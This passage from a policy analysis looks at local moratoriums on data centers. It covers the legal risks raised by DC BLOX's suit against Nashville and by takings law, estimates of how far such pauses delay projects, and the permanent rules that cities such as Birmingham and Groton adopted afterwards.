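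Oklahoma City's pause covers "construction on, expansion of, or use of property" for a data center, and exempts two pending rezonings. On the day of the vote, Trevor Francis, who was overseeing a redevelopment for the energy company Expand, told the council that the measure would block his project because the project included enlarging Expand's data center. He said the data center would take no power from the public grid and would recirculate its cooling water, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council puts hold on data centers to study electricity, water use*. If so, it would have avoided two of the main problems the city wanted to study. A pause that covers expansions also stops those that would avoid such problems, unless the council writes a workable exception.

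Permanent rules can treat expansions more flexibly than a pause can. In August, the council in Fayetteville, Arkansas, advanced rules that would require a data center to get its city permit amended before expanding, according to Platt (2026) in *MAP*. The city could then judge the addition on its own effects without having to decide whether it counts as a new data center.

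## Can a local pause survive a legal challenge?

A short pause can probably survive a legal challenge if it has an end date and the city is actually drafting rules while it lasts. The greater risk to a city is usually a project owner who claims vested rights and argues that the pause doesn't apply to that project. Nashville is the closest comparison for Memphis because it is under the same state law and its pause lasted 133 days, two fewer than the one Memphis adopted.

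### The land beside the Nashville Zoo

DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, wanted to build a data center on 23 acres next to the Nashville zoo. The plan was for 10 MW, according to Baxtel's *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*, or about 1% of the computing load at Colossus 2. More than half a million people signed a petition against it, according to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*.

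The public radio station WPLN (2026) warned in July that new rules might come too late to affect DC BLOX. The company had applied for a building permit a few weeks earlier, and Tennessee's amended vesting law might protect it from anything the council passed afterward.

The council of Metro, the combined government of Nashville and Davidson County, still voted unanimously on 21 July to pause all data center permits until 1 December, and it passed permanent regulations at the same meeting, Nashville Scene reported. The regulations restrict where data centers can go based on their size and energy use, and limit their noise and how often they can burn fossil fuels on site, according to WPLN.

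Mayor Freddie O'Connell also proposed taking the land by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. DC BLOX paid $23 million for the site in late July. Early on 5 August, the council approved the proposal 27-5, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). The vote authorized the city to pursue the land but did not transfer it.

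Eminent domain avoids most of the argument over vested rights, because a company can't build on land it no longer owns. But if DC BLOX had a protected right to build a data center, the land would probably be worth more, and the city would have to pay for that. The company had offered a cheaper compromise in which it would divide the property, build on part of it and let the zoo acquire the rest.

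Memphis could not easily copy this approach, because the Nashville property was a $23 million one and Colossus 2 cost tens of billions. Memphis could perhaps afford some of the empty land around Minihard, but buying it would not affect the buildings already there.

### What DC BLOX claimed

DC BLOX sued Metro in federal court on 11 August. It asked the court to block the moratorium and the new regulations, and to award damages.

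The complaint called the moratorium a "targeted attack" and cited public remarks by O'Connell and the moratorium's sponsor, council member Courtney Johnston. It also alleged that Wally Dietz, Metro's legal director at the time, had said in a phone call on 12 June that the city would do whatever it could to stop the project. If Dietz said that, his statement would help the company's case.

Officials can oppose a particular project and still pass a valid law. To win an equal protection claim on its own behalf, a company generally has to show that the government intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis for doing so. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a dispute over a water connection. DC BLOX said Metro kept processing another data center's pending application while putting its own permits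 on hold, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). Such unequal treatment would be more useful evidence than officials' angry speeches, unless the other application was further along, which would give Metro a rational basis.

The company also claimed vested rights, since the zoning allowed a data center when it applied. Reports of the complaint differ on the status of its permits. The Nashville Banner wrote that DC BLOX said it had secured the necessary permits before the rules changed, but Axios reported that the company's demolition, grading and building permits were not being processed. The second account fits better, since the company sued to have processing resume.

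DC BLOX said that the site had housed a data center before, when the insurance and technology company Asurion had its headquarters there. Baxtel considers this an overstatement and describes the property as a former office campus with some data center functions. A server room for one company's headquarters is weak support for a right to build a 10 MW commercial facility.

### Why the judge dismissed the suit

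Judge Eli Richardson dismissed DC BLOX's suit in October without prejudice, so the company could file again. One reason was that the complaint was inconsistent about what type of property interest the company claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

Takings and due process claims both start with a property interest. Owning land, having a contract to buy it and having a right to a building permit are different interests, and a moratorium affects each differently. DC BLOX completed its purchase in late July, around the time the council voted, so it may have owned the land for only part of the dispute. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026) reported that the judge found the company unclear about which rights it had lost in connection with the purchase.

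Richardson also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have lifted the pause while the case continued. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, described the suit as "largely dismissed", which suggests that some of it survived. Byrom's account is harder to follow. The headline says the whole suit was thrown out, but the article says the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to explain those three more clearly. Perhaps they were the only claims the company could file again.

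DC BLOX apparently kept the case going. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reported that a federal judge would hear arguments on 1 December in the company's "appeal" of the dismissal. An appeal would normally go to a panel of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, so a hearing before one judge more likely concerned an amended complaint or a request to reconsider.

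Akers reported that the opinion was scathing about the company's legal position. However, a ruling that a complaint fails to identify the property at stake doesn't establish that the moratorium was lawful. The denied injunction is somewhat encouraging for Memphis, but a developer with a clearer complaint could get a different result.

### Office, warehouse or data center?

DC BLOX had more success for a while with Nashville's zoning staff. In a 10 November letter, zoning administrator Joel Hargis told the city's Board of Zoning Appeals that Metro could not apply the new data center rules to the project.

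Hargis had first classified the proposal as an office after conceptual discussions with DC BLOX in March. On 17 July, four days before the council voted, the company supplied construction floor plans, and Hargis changed the classification to a warehouse because the building would mostly store computers. The existing zoning allowed both uses. Hargis acknowledged that the building would have counted as a data center under the new rules, but said state law required the city to use the rules in effect when the company applied.

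Johnston objected that developers could then claim vested rights with incomplete applications. She said they "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and call it a site plan. Her example exaggerates the flaws in DC BLOX's floor plans, but a rule that starts protection at filing does have this weakness.

On 3 December, the Board of Zoning Appeals sided with Johnston and the zoo in the cases they had brought, ruling that DC BLOX could not proceed under the old rules, according to Montesinos (2026) in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*. The new rules do not allow a data center on the site. The company can challenge the decision in court, as Elliott notes in *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*. A judge would then have to choose between the board and the city's own zoning administrator, which would put Metro's lawyers in an awkward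 position.

By then the pause had ended. It expired on 1 December, and developers could file again under the new regulations. Community groups wanted an extension, and the council was advancing a bill that would require operators to plan for closing their facilities, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Expires as Council Advances Decommissioning Bill* (2026). (Focal News calls the pause six months long, but 21 July to 1 December is less than four and a half.)

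The permanent rules mattered more to DC BLOX than the pause did. If Nashville had passed only a moratorium, the company could have resumed its application in December under the old code.

### Power and procedure

A city has only the powers its state gives it, so a developer's lawyers will usually check first whether the state lets the city adopt a moratorium. If it doesn't, the length and purpose of the pause don't matter.

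Hill County's pause on data centers, apparently the first by a Texas county, lasted two weeks. A developer sued for $100 million, and on 4 June 2026 the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the pause with a checklist for developers, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commission, said the checklist was on firmer legal ground. The developer said the moratorium had made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reports that the suit also challenged the county's authority to adopt the measure. That challenge was a serious problem because Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have little zoning power. No court had ruled against Hill County, but a $100 million claim is a serious threat to a rural county.

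Tennessee cities have zoning power. The state's vesting statute also specifies what happens to a developer's vesting period during a moratorium, so the legislature must have assumed that local governments could adopt one. This helps Memphis, but it doesn't settle how long a pause may last or which projects it may stop.

The city must also follow the right procedure. North Carolina's unusually specific statute requires the council to describe the problem, explain why other measures would be inadequate, set an end date and list what it will do in the meantime. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Chatham County of giving in to community pressure and adopting a 12-month pause "without regard to the controlling statutes". The company says it had invested $11 million in a 750 MW project on land zoned for heavy industry, and that this gave it vested rights before the pause, according to North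 State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

Kentucky Industrial Alliance (2026) sued over a moratorium in Cave City, Kentucky. The developer argues that the city council violated state planning law and interfered with the developer's right to have a joint city-county planning commission consider a plan it had already filed. This argument can succeed even if a court thinks the pause was a good idea, because it concerns which body gets to decide.

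Developers often have to argue their case before a local board before they can go to court. In DeKalb County, Georgia, planning staff cited the county's moratorium in June when they refused to accept an application to change a site's use to a data center. Shadowbox Studios and a partner appealed, claiming vested rights. County staff advised the zoning board to uphold the refusal and noted that officials' decisions are presumed valid, so the appellants have to prove that the refusal was wrong (DeKalb County, 2026).

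Tennessee requires published notice and a public hearing before a city amends its zoning ordinance. A developer could argue that a moratorium on zoning approvals is effectively an amendment and needs the same steps. Memphis can reduce that risk with little effort by holding the hearing whether or not the law requires it.

### Purpose and length

Courts generally accept that a city may stop applications while it writes rules. The justification weakens if the city isn't writing anything.

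Nashville was unusual in passing the pause and the permanent regulations on the same night. DC BLOX could argue that the planning was finished and the pause was meant only to stop its project. But Johnston said the council needed time to refine the rules, particularly on the environment. Cortese, another council member, had called the moratorium a "critical companion measure" because the final framework might take several months. The decommissioning bill suggests that the council did keep working, which is better evidence of a planning purpose than a statement in the ordinance.

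There is no fixed limit on how long a pause can reasonably last. A city that needs to rewrite its entire zoning code can justify more time than one adding a definition and a noise limit. It also helps to set a schedule and keep to it, because a council that misses its own deadlines without explanation will have trouble justifying another six months.

### When a delay becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can amount to a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule denying an owner all economically beneficial use of land generally requires compensation. A moratorium on all construction can look like such a rule while it lasts.

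The controlling case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted development around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, under two successive measures, while it prepared a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that temporarily losing all use of their land was automatically a taking, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 6-3. It reasoned that the land would recover value when the halt ended, so courts had to consider the entire property over its whole life, not just during the halt.

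Owners can still win under the older test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts weigh the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but it did not make one year a limit. If an owner proves a temporary taking, the government must pay for the period the taking lasted, even if it has since repealed the rule.

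Data center pauses are usually much milder than the Tahoe moratorium. An owner of industrial land can still lease it for storage or build a warehouse, so the land rarely loses every use. A developer that bought expensive land because the code allowed data centers by right has a stronger argument based on its expectations.

In a Nashville case in August 2026, the Sixth Circuit warned about open-ended delays. SW Nashville, a developer, had applied in June 2022 to build housing that the zoning allowed by right. Nashville's Metro government put an indefinite hold on the application because it might need some of the land for a road. Four years later the hold was still in place, and the company said the property was costing it about $200,000 a month.

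In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville*, a federal trial judge dismissed the developer's case as premature because Metro had never formally approved or denied the permit. The Sixth Circuit reversed, and Hermandorfer (2026) wrote that the freeze was "a property-use decision made, not a decision delayed." The developer could therefore pursue its takings and due process claims, though the court did not decide whether it should win them.

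The decision makes it easier to challenge a hold in court, but it helps a developer less against an ordinary moratorium. Metro's hold was outside the permit process, had no end date, and was not tied to a change in the code. A 135-day moratorium passed by ordinance differs in all three respects. Hermandorfer also quotes an earlier Sixth Circuit ruling that a delay must be "extraordinary" to amount to a taking.

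A pause may be easier to challenge if it has no process for exceptions. Under Sixth Circuit precedent, a zoning decision may not be final until the owner has asked for a variance and been refused. If an ordinance allows no exceptions, the owner has nothing to ask for and can go to court sooner. Savannah's narrow exception process may therefore protect the city even if the city never grants a request.

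### Janika White's question

Councilwoman Janika White asked in August whether the Memphis pause would expose the city to litigation. It would, because a company can sue over almost any pause and SpaceXAI can afford very good lawyers, but a lawsuit would not necessarily succeed.

Council attorney Allan Wade cautioned that the city could not continue a moratorium indefinitely and would no longer need one once it had rules. This was narrower than a warning that the ordinance was illegal, and it is consistent with *Tahoe-Sierra* and with the Sixth Circuit's treatment of Nashville's hold.

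| Possible claim | Long pause, 12 or 18 months | 135-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| The city lacked the power | Weak | Weak |
| The council skipped a required step | Weaker, since it had passed two earlier readings | Stronger, unless the council can show how it met the three-vote rule |
| The pause lasted too long | Plausible at 18 months | Weak, unless the council keeps extending it |
| The pause took property | Weak for most industrial land | Very weak |
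| A particular project had vested rights | Strong for a complete application filed in time | Equally strong |

A shorter pause carries less legal risk, but mostly from claims about its length and takings claims, where Memphis was already fairly safe. If a Memphis landowner had the same holding costs as SW Nashville, a 135-day pause would cost it just under $900,000 and an 18-month pause $3.6 million. The smaller sum may not be worth a federal lawsuit. A suit over a short pause may also outlast the pause, as DC BLOX's did. Once the pause expires, a judge can no longer lift it, and the developer has to argue about damages or the rules that came next.

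Extensions would reduce this advantage. The Tahoe agency imposed its halt through two consecutive measures, and the Supreme Court considered their combined length of 32 months. A court could likewise count Memphis's original pause and any extensions together.

The short pause may be more vulnerable on procedure, because it is unclear how it met the three-vote rule. A developer's lawyer would check this before considering constitutional claims. Any such defect would also be the easiest to fix, because the council could pass the measure again in compliance with the rule.

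Vesting does not depend on how long a pause lasts. Tennessee law may protect a project with a compliant application already on file, as Minihard probably had, from either a 135-day or an 18-month pause.

Favorable zoning alone probably does not give a developer a vested right to build. In *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*, neighbors of two Nashville projects sued over ordinances allowing taller buildings. The trial court held that passing the ordinances gave the developers vested rights. The Tennessee Court of Appeals found that the trial court had misapplied vesting law, but the neighbors still lost.

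Smiley's remarks about SpaceXAI would certainly appear in any complaint, as O'Connell's and Johnston's did. They are less damaging than what Dietz allegedly said, because Smiley complained about a lack of notice and rules and did not promise to stop a project by any means available. The long pause's broad definition would also have helped, because an ordinance that stops every data center in the city, including small ones, is hard to portray as an attack on one company.

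### What a state can take away

A state legislature can end most of these arguments by changing what cities are allowed to do. It can forbid moratoriums, cap their length, exempt certain projects or make data centers a by-right use in some places. It can also protect local power over data centers, as South Dakota's SB 135 does.

Tennessee's 2025 law limits local pauses without banning them. It moved vesting up to the date of application, so a pause can reach fewer projects. If the law were amended so that even an incomplete application counted, a pause would be nearly useless against developers who follow the council's agendas, because they could file before it took effect. An amendment requiring a complete application would help cities, and would probably have prevented much of Nashville's dispute over the floor plans.

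Memphis has some protection as a home rule city, because the Tennessee constitution bars the legislature from passing laws aimed at a single home rule city. But the legislature can still pass a general law that applies statewide. It returns in January 2027, when the 135-day pause should still be in effect.

Congress could override local zoning too, at least for projects with a strong enough link to interstate commerce or national security, but that would be a much bigger step. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump asked for a proposal to override many of them, but he told the drafters to leave alone state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. The Justice Department's intervention in Southaven concerned air permits, so a judge could accept its arguments without limiting what Memphis can do with its zoning code.

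## Do local pauses slow data centers or change how they are built?

Local pauses have delayed few large data centers so far. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that only 2.3 GW (11%) of the about 21 GW planned in areas with moratoriums was likely to be late. The rules that councils write during a pause probably have more effect than the delay, because they apply to every later project. But some of those rules still let developers build without a public hearing.

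### Three projects out of 21 GW

The 2.3 GW comes from three projects, according to Tom's Hardware, averaging almost 800 MW each. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of data centers to come online in 2027. Even if all three projects had been due that year, they would make up 6% of that capacity.

The firm's analyst, Maya Barkin, checked the projects one at a time. The estimate draws on a commercial database, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 facilities. According to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), the firm's staff read local filings, look at satellite images for signs of progress such as rooftop cooling equipment, and review each site dozens of times a year.

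A pause delays a project only if it covers the site, stops an approval the project still needs, and lasts beyond the date the developer needs that approval. Barkin found that most pauses do not meet all three conditions.

Many local pauses are in places with little data center development to stop. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues pointed to moratoriums in Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White counties in Indiana, none of which had a data center or anything beyond early-stage plans. Maine's vetoed statewide pause would have affected less than 5 MW of planned capacity, by the firm's count.

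Other pauses do not block a project's permit, because the developer already has it or the council exempts the project, as Tulsa did with the first two phases of Project Anthem.

Short pauses may have little effect partly because data centers already take years to develop. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A 135-day pause is about 9% of four years, and developers can use the time for other work. SpaceXAI builds much faster, so a short pause could delay its projects proportionally more.

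The estimate has risen by 0.8 GW since September, when the firm put the likely delay at 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). The increase is about the size of one of the three projects, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

SemiAnalysis sells its data to large technology companies, chip vendors and investors. Many of these customers would like to hear that construction is on schedule, but they would also lose money on a bad forecast, so the firm has a reason to be accurate. The bigger problem is that non-subscribers can't check the project list.

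The firm keeps low-probability projects out of its construction timelines, so the audit may not count a pause that ends one of them as a delay. The 2.3 GW figure also excludes Texas's freeze on state environmental permits, and because the audit covers moratoriums, it doesn't measure the effect of permanent rules.

### Does $68 billion contradict 2.3 GW?

Data Center Watch, which tracks projects that opposition has blocked or delayed, released its second-quarter 2026 report in September. Headlines in Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion. For the first quarter, Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that local campaigns led developers to cancel 20 proposed projects worth $41 billion.

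Whether these figures are much larger than SemiAnalysis's depends on what a gigawatt costs. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Colossus 2 ($35.8 billion for 946 MW), $68 billion would pay for about 1.8 GW. At the price of the data center proposed in Tonawanda, New York ($2 billion for 300 MW), it would pay for about 10 GW. The two prices probably differ mainly because of chips, which developers may or may not include when they announce a price.

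| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Barkin and colleagues, September | 1.5 GW of about 20 GW | Projects that local restrictions would probably delay |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware, October | 2.3 GW of about 21 GW | The same, without the Texas permit freeze |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter | $68 billion | Projects that opposition disrupted |
| Water Foundation, first quarter | 20 projects, $41 billion | Projects canceled after local campaigns |

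The dollar figures also cover opposition in general, which can stop a project without a moratorium. A council can refuse a rezoning, or a developer can withdraw after a bad public meeting.

Many canceled projects might never have opened anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents often defeat speculative rezonings but rarely slow a funded project already under way. They use Texas to show how much speculation there is. By April, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large users, nearly five times the grid's record demand. SemiAnalysis considered 311 GW of that to be phantom data centers.

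That is a good reason not to count every withdrawn announcement as lost capacity. Some capacity may still be lost, though, because a data center that opens in 2030 also starts as a plan with no equipment on order.

### Late by whose schedule?

The measured length of a delay depends on the original schedule, which may have been unrealistic. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey within four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months because of late equipment and slow installation. The project, which involved no moratorium, was more than six months late by the developer's schedule but very fast by the industry's usual standards.

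The same problem affects a widely repeated claim that half of the data centers due in 2026 would be late or canceled. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, was still reporting a version of it in July. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace it to an April Bloomberg article based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which estimated that only 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. They say both numbers are far off. The Bloomberg article was about a shortage of electrical equipment, so even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of moratoriums.

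Relocation is harder to count than delay. If a developer withdraws from one town and files in the next, a tracker may record a cancellation and a new project for the same amount of computing. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that investment moves elsewhere when a community rejects it. Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so its blog is not strong evidence, but SpaceXAI's construction in Southaven shows how easily a company can build on both sides of a city limit.

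These counts omit projects that were never proposed. If SpaceXAI had planned another building in Whitehaven but put it in Southaven because of the pause, Memphis would have no application to list as delayed or canceled. Early pauses such as the one in Independence County, Arkansas, are especially hard to judge because an audit of known projects would show no effect even if the moratorium turned away several developers.

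A researcher could look for this effect by comparing new applications in places that paused with those in similar places that did not. Similar places would be hard to find, since councils often pause because developers are already interested. Until someone does this, the 11% is best understood as an estimate of short-term disruption to known projects that were likely to be built.

### Why 2028 is different from 2027

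Local pauses can do little about most of the data centers due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW that year in the 20 states with the most capacity, and about three-quarters of that capacity was under construction by 1 November. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 GW at an advanced stage on just 40 campuses.

The firm was responding to investor Brad Gerstner's hunch that only about 25 GW would be built in 2027. The 40 campuses alone would supply nearly all of that, and the firm says it is tracking several hundred other sites at an advanced stage. Gerstner's number looks too low unless many nearly finished projects run into trouble.

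SemiAnalysis expects another 62.2 GW in the United States in 2028, and developers had not started building most of it. Those projects are much more exposed to pauses because they are more likely to need permits that a government could withhold. A developer that has to break ground in spring 2027 to open in 2028 would struggle to meet that date after a one-year pause.

The October audit's low estimate may therefore soon be out of date. Bommarito noted in April that governments were adopting, extending and replacing moratoriums almost weekly, and many 2028 projects will need approvals while those measures are in force.

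### The Texas permit freeze

Barkin and colleagues consider a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their construction forecast. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity they expect in 2028, or about 18 GW. That is roughly eight times the 2.3 GW that local pauses were likely to delay.

Texas halted new grid connections on 3 August, pending an audit. On 21 September, it also froze permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

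The permit freeze matters because many developers no longer wait for a grid connection. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. It reports that OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines. A developer held up by the grid audit in August could still have planned an on-site power plant, as xAI did in Memphis, but after 21 September a plant that still needed a TCEQ permit was held up too.

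To avoid a statewide freeze, developers would also have to leave Texas, not just move to the next county.

Before the TCEQ freeze, the energy research group BloombergNEF had already estimated that the pause on grid connections put 20% of the national pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Like SemiAnalysis's 21 GW, this figure measures capacity at risk, and the capacity that is actually late could be much smaller.

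The outcome depends mostly on how long the freeze lasts. ERCOT planned to file its audit by 10 December 2026, but the filing does not restart permitting by itself. If the state resumes permits soon afterward, the freeze will have lasted about three months, which some projects can absorb. If the state waits for the legislature to finish in May 2027, the freeze will have lasted about eight months, and waiting for new laws to take effect could extend it to nearly a year.

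In October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits for data centers through 1 July 2027. After the November elections, Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, expected pauses in some of the largest markets and new regulations across the country, including in Texas. Thomas did not expect the data center boom to end. Governors who could pause projects may also decide not to.

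### A power plant redesigned in New Mexico

Opposition can change a data center's design even without a pause. Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was supposed to run on two separate gas power plants. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the developer applied for permits that would cap each plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides just below 250 tons a year, the threshold for much stricter federal rules.

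State regulators found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead, with a target of about 37 tons a year, compared with the almost 500 that the two original plants together would have been allowed.

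The new design still needed a gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. SemiAnalysis had estimated that the campus would first have power in 2027, but changed its estimate to 2029. Oracle, however, told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

If SemiAnalysis is right, ordinary permitting will have delayed Project Jupiter far longer than most moratoriums would have. Permitting also led to a cleaner design. A city that wants the same result needs a standard that developers must meet, and a moratorium only gives the city time to write one.

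### Rules that followed a pause

Local rules for data centers are new almost everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures in 24 states. Voters or officials passed 33 of them in 2026, compared with six in 2025 and two in 2024. The sample is not exhaustive. Some places, such as Little Rock, wrote rules without pausing first.

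Four pauses that have ended led to very different results.

| Place | How the pause ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Groton, Connecticut | One-year pause on data centers above 5,000 square feet | Ban on those above 12,500 square feet |
| Mason, Michigan | Lifted in under five weeks | A new zoning district |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Expired on 1 December 2026 | Limits on location, noise and burning fossil fuels on site |
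| Hill County, Texas | Repealed after two weeks and a lawsuit | A checklist for developers |

Groton's result was the strictest, but its ban is narrower than its pause, because data centers between 5,000 and 12,500 square feet can apply again. At the density of the 150 MW project proposed in Cleveland, a 12,500-square-foot data center would have a capacity of about 6 MW, so the ban still excludes anything close to a modern AI campus.

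Nashville's rules do more to change how developers build. A limit on burning fossil fuels would have been directly relevant to Colossus 1, and a noise limit can affect which cooling equipment developers choose and where they put it. But the council passed the rules on the same night as the pause, so it could have passed most of them without a pause.

SemiAnalysis gives a low estimate of delays but takes the rules seriously. In June posts collected by PulseAugur, the firm wrote that moratoriums eventually expire "while laws don't", and that a one-year pause can give governments time to write the rules they want. It thought the number of moratoriums mattered less than how many projects would remain viable under the new regulations and electricity prices. This is consistent with the audit, which measures only what happens during a pause.

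### Birmingham's 20 conditions

In June 2026, the city council in Birmingham, Alabama, voted 6-3 for an ordinance that sets 20 conditions for hyperscale data centers, on matters including size, power and water. A six-month moratorium was still in force, and the new rules would apply once it lifted, according to GovTech's *Birmingham, Ala., City Council Addresses Data Center Vote*. The ordinance also regulates three other types of data center, mostly according to their size and electricity use.

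Residents spoke for hours at the almost five-hour meeting, and many wanted specific noise conditions and more public review. But zoning staff had removed a special exception requirement from the final draft, so a hyperscale project that meets all 20 conditions can now go ahead without a public hearing.

This is a reasonable trade if the conditions are good. Developers know in advance what they have to build, and the city doesn't have to negotiate each project separately. But any problem the council did not foresee will be hard to fix later, because staff must approve any plan that complies. The lack of specific noise conditions is therefore more serious than it would be if projects required hearings.

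Council member Josh Vasa, who voted for the ordinance, said amending it would have added four weeks for public notice and a new hearing. Vasa worried that existing data centers could request expansions under the old rules during that time. That seems unlikely, because the moratorium barred applications to expand as well as to build. One of the main reasons to have a moratorium is to avoid a rushed vote, and unless this one was about to end or had a loophole, the council could have used the four weeks to add a noise standard.

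Council president Wardine Alexander voted no. Alexander had learned the scope of Nebius's multibillion-dollar AI data center in the Oxmoor Valley neighborhood only after it was under way, because Birmingham doesn't bring such projects to the council first. The project is exempt from both the pause and the new rules unless Nebius expands its plans. The ordinance leaves Alexander's complaint about late notice mostly unresolved, and Memphis's draft rules will leave the same problem if they keep data centers as a by-right use.

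The council could still amend the ordinance, as council member Crystal Smitherman said, but a later amendment might not apply to a developer who has already filed a plan.

### Finding out what a data center will use

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that pauses will not slow projects already under way, which fits the SemiAnalysis audit. The think tank says a moratorium will work only if officials use the time to gather data, make companies disclose more, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. Otherwise, it expects the pause to quiet the conflicts only temporarily.

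The Brookings commentary is probably right that estimates of data centers' effects on water, power and pollution vary widely because analysts lack access to companies' own data. If a council doesn't get better data during its pause, it can only guess at a suitable limit.

The argument is weaker for basic zoning, because a city does not need a company's data to define a data center, require a hearing or set a minimum distance from homes. A city could adopt these rules during a pause even if it did no research, and they would have addressed much of what JB Smiley Jr. complained about in Memphis.

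Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* calls moratoriums a "blunt policy instrument". It suggests that governments and companies could address many concerns before a pause becomes necessary, through disclosure, consultation, and measures to save resources and cut emissions. That would be better than a pause, but a company with by-right zoning may not be willing to talk without the threat of one.

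The Urban Institute, a Washington research group, has published a checklist for councils that pause, *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026). It covers what officials should ask, whom they should involve and which policy tools they have. It is also meant for use before a project breaks ground, so cities without a moratorium can use it too. Tech Policy Press has compiled another list from 17 public guides. With these guides, a small planning department no longer has to start from nothing, which weakens the case for a very long pause.

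It helps to ask about water early because, as the Water Foundation explains, a data center's direct water use depends largely on the design of its cooling system, which is much easier to change before construction. The foundation recommends that companies report their projected and actual water use, including peak demand. A yearly average can hide high use during the hottest weeks, when a city's pipes may already be close to their limit.

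An advocate quoted by The Real News Network said that stronger moratoriums last longer and require detailed studies that officials should not rush. Memphis probably can't finish such studies during its short pause. Even without them, the council could require every future applicant to state its peak water demand, cooling method and power source, and let staff reject applications that omit this information.
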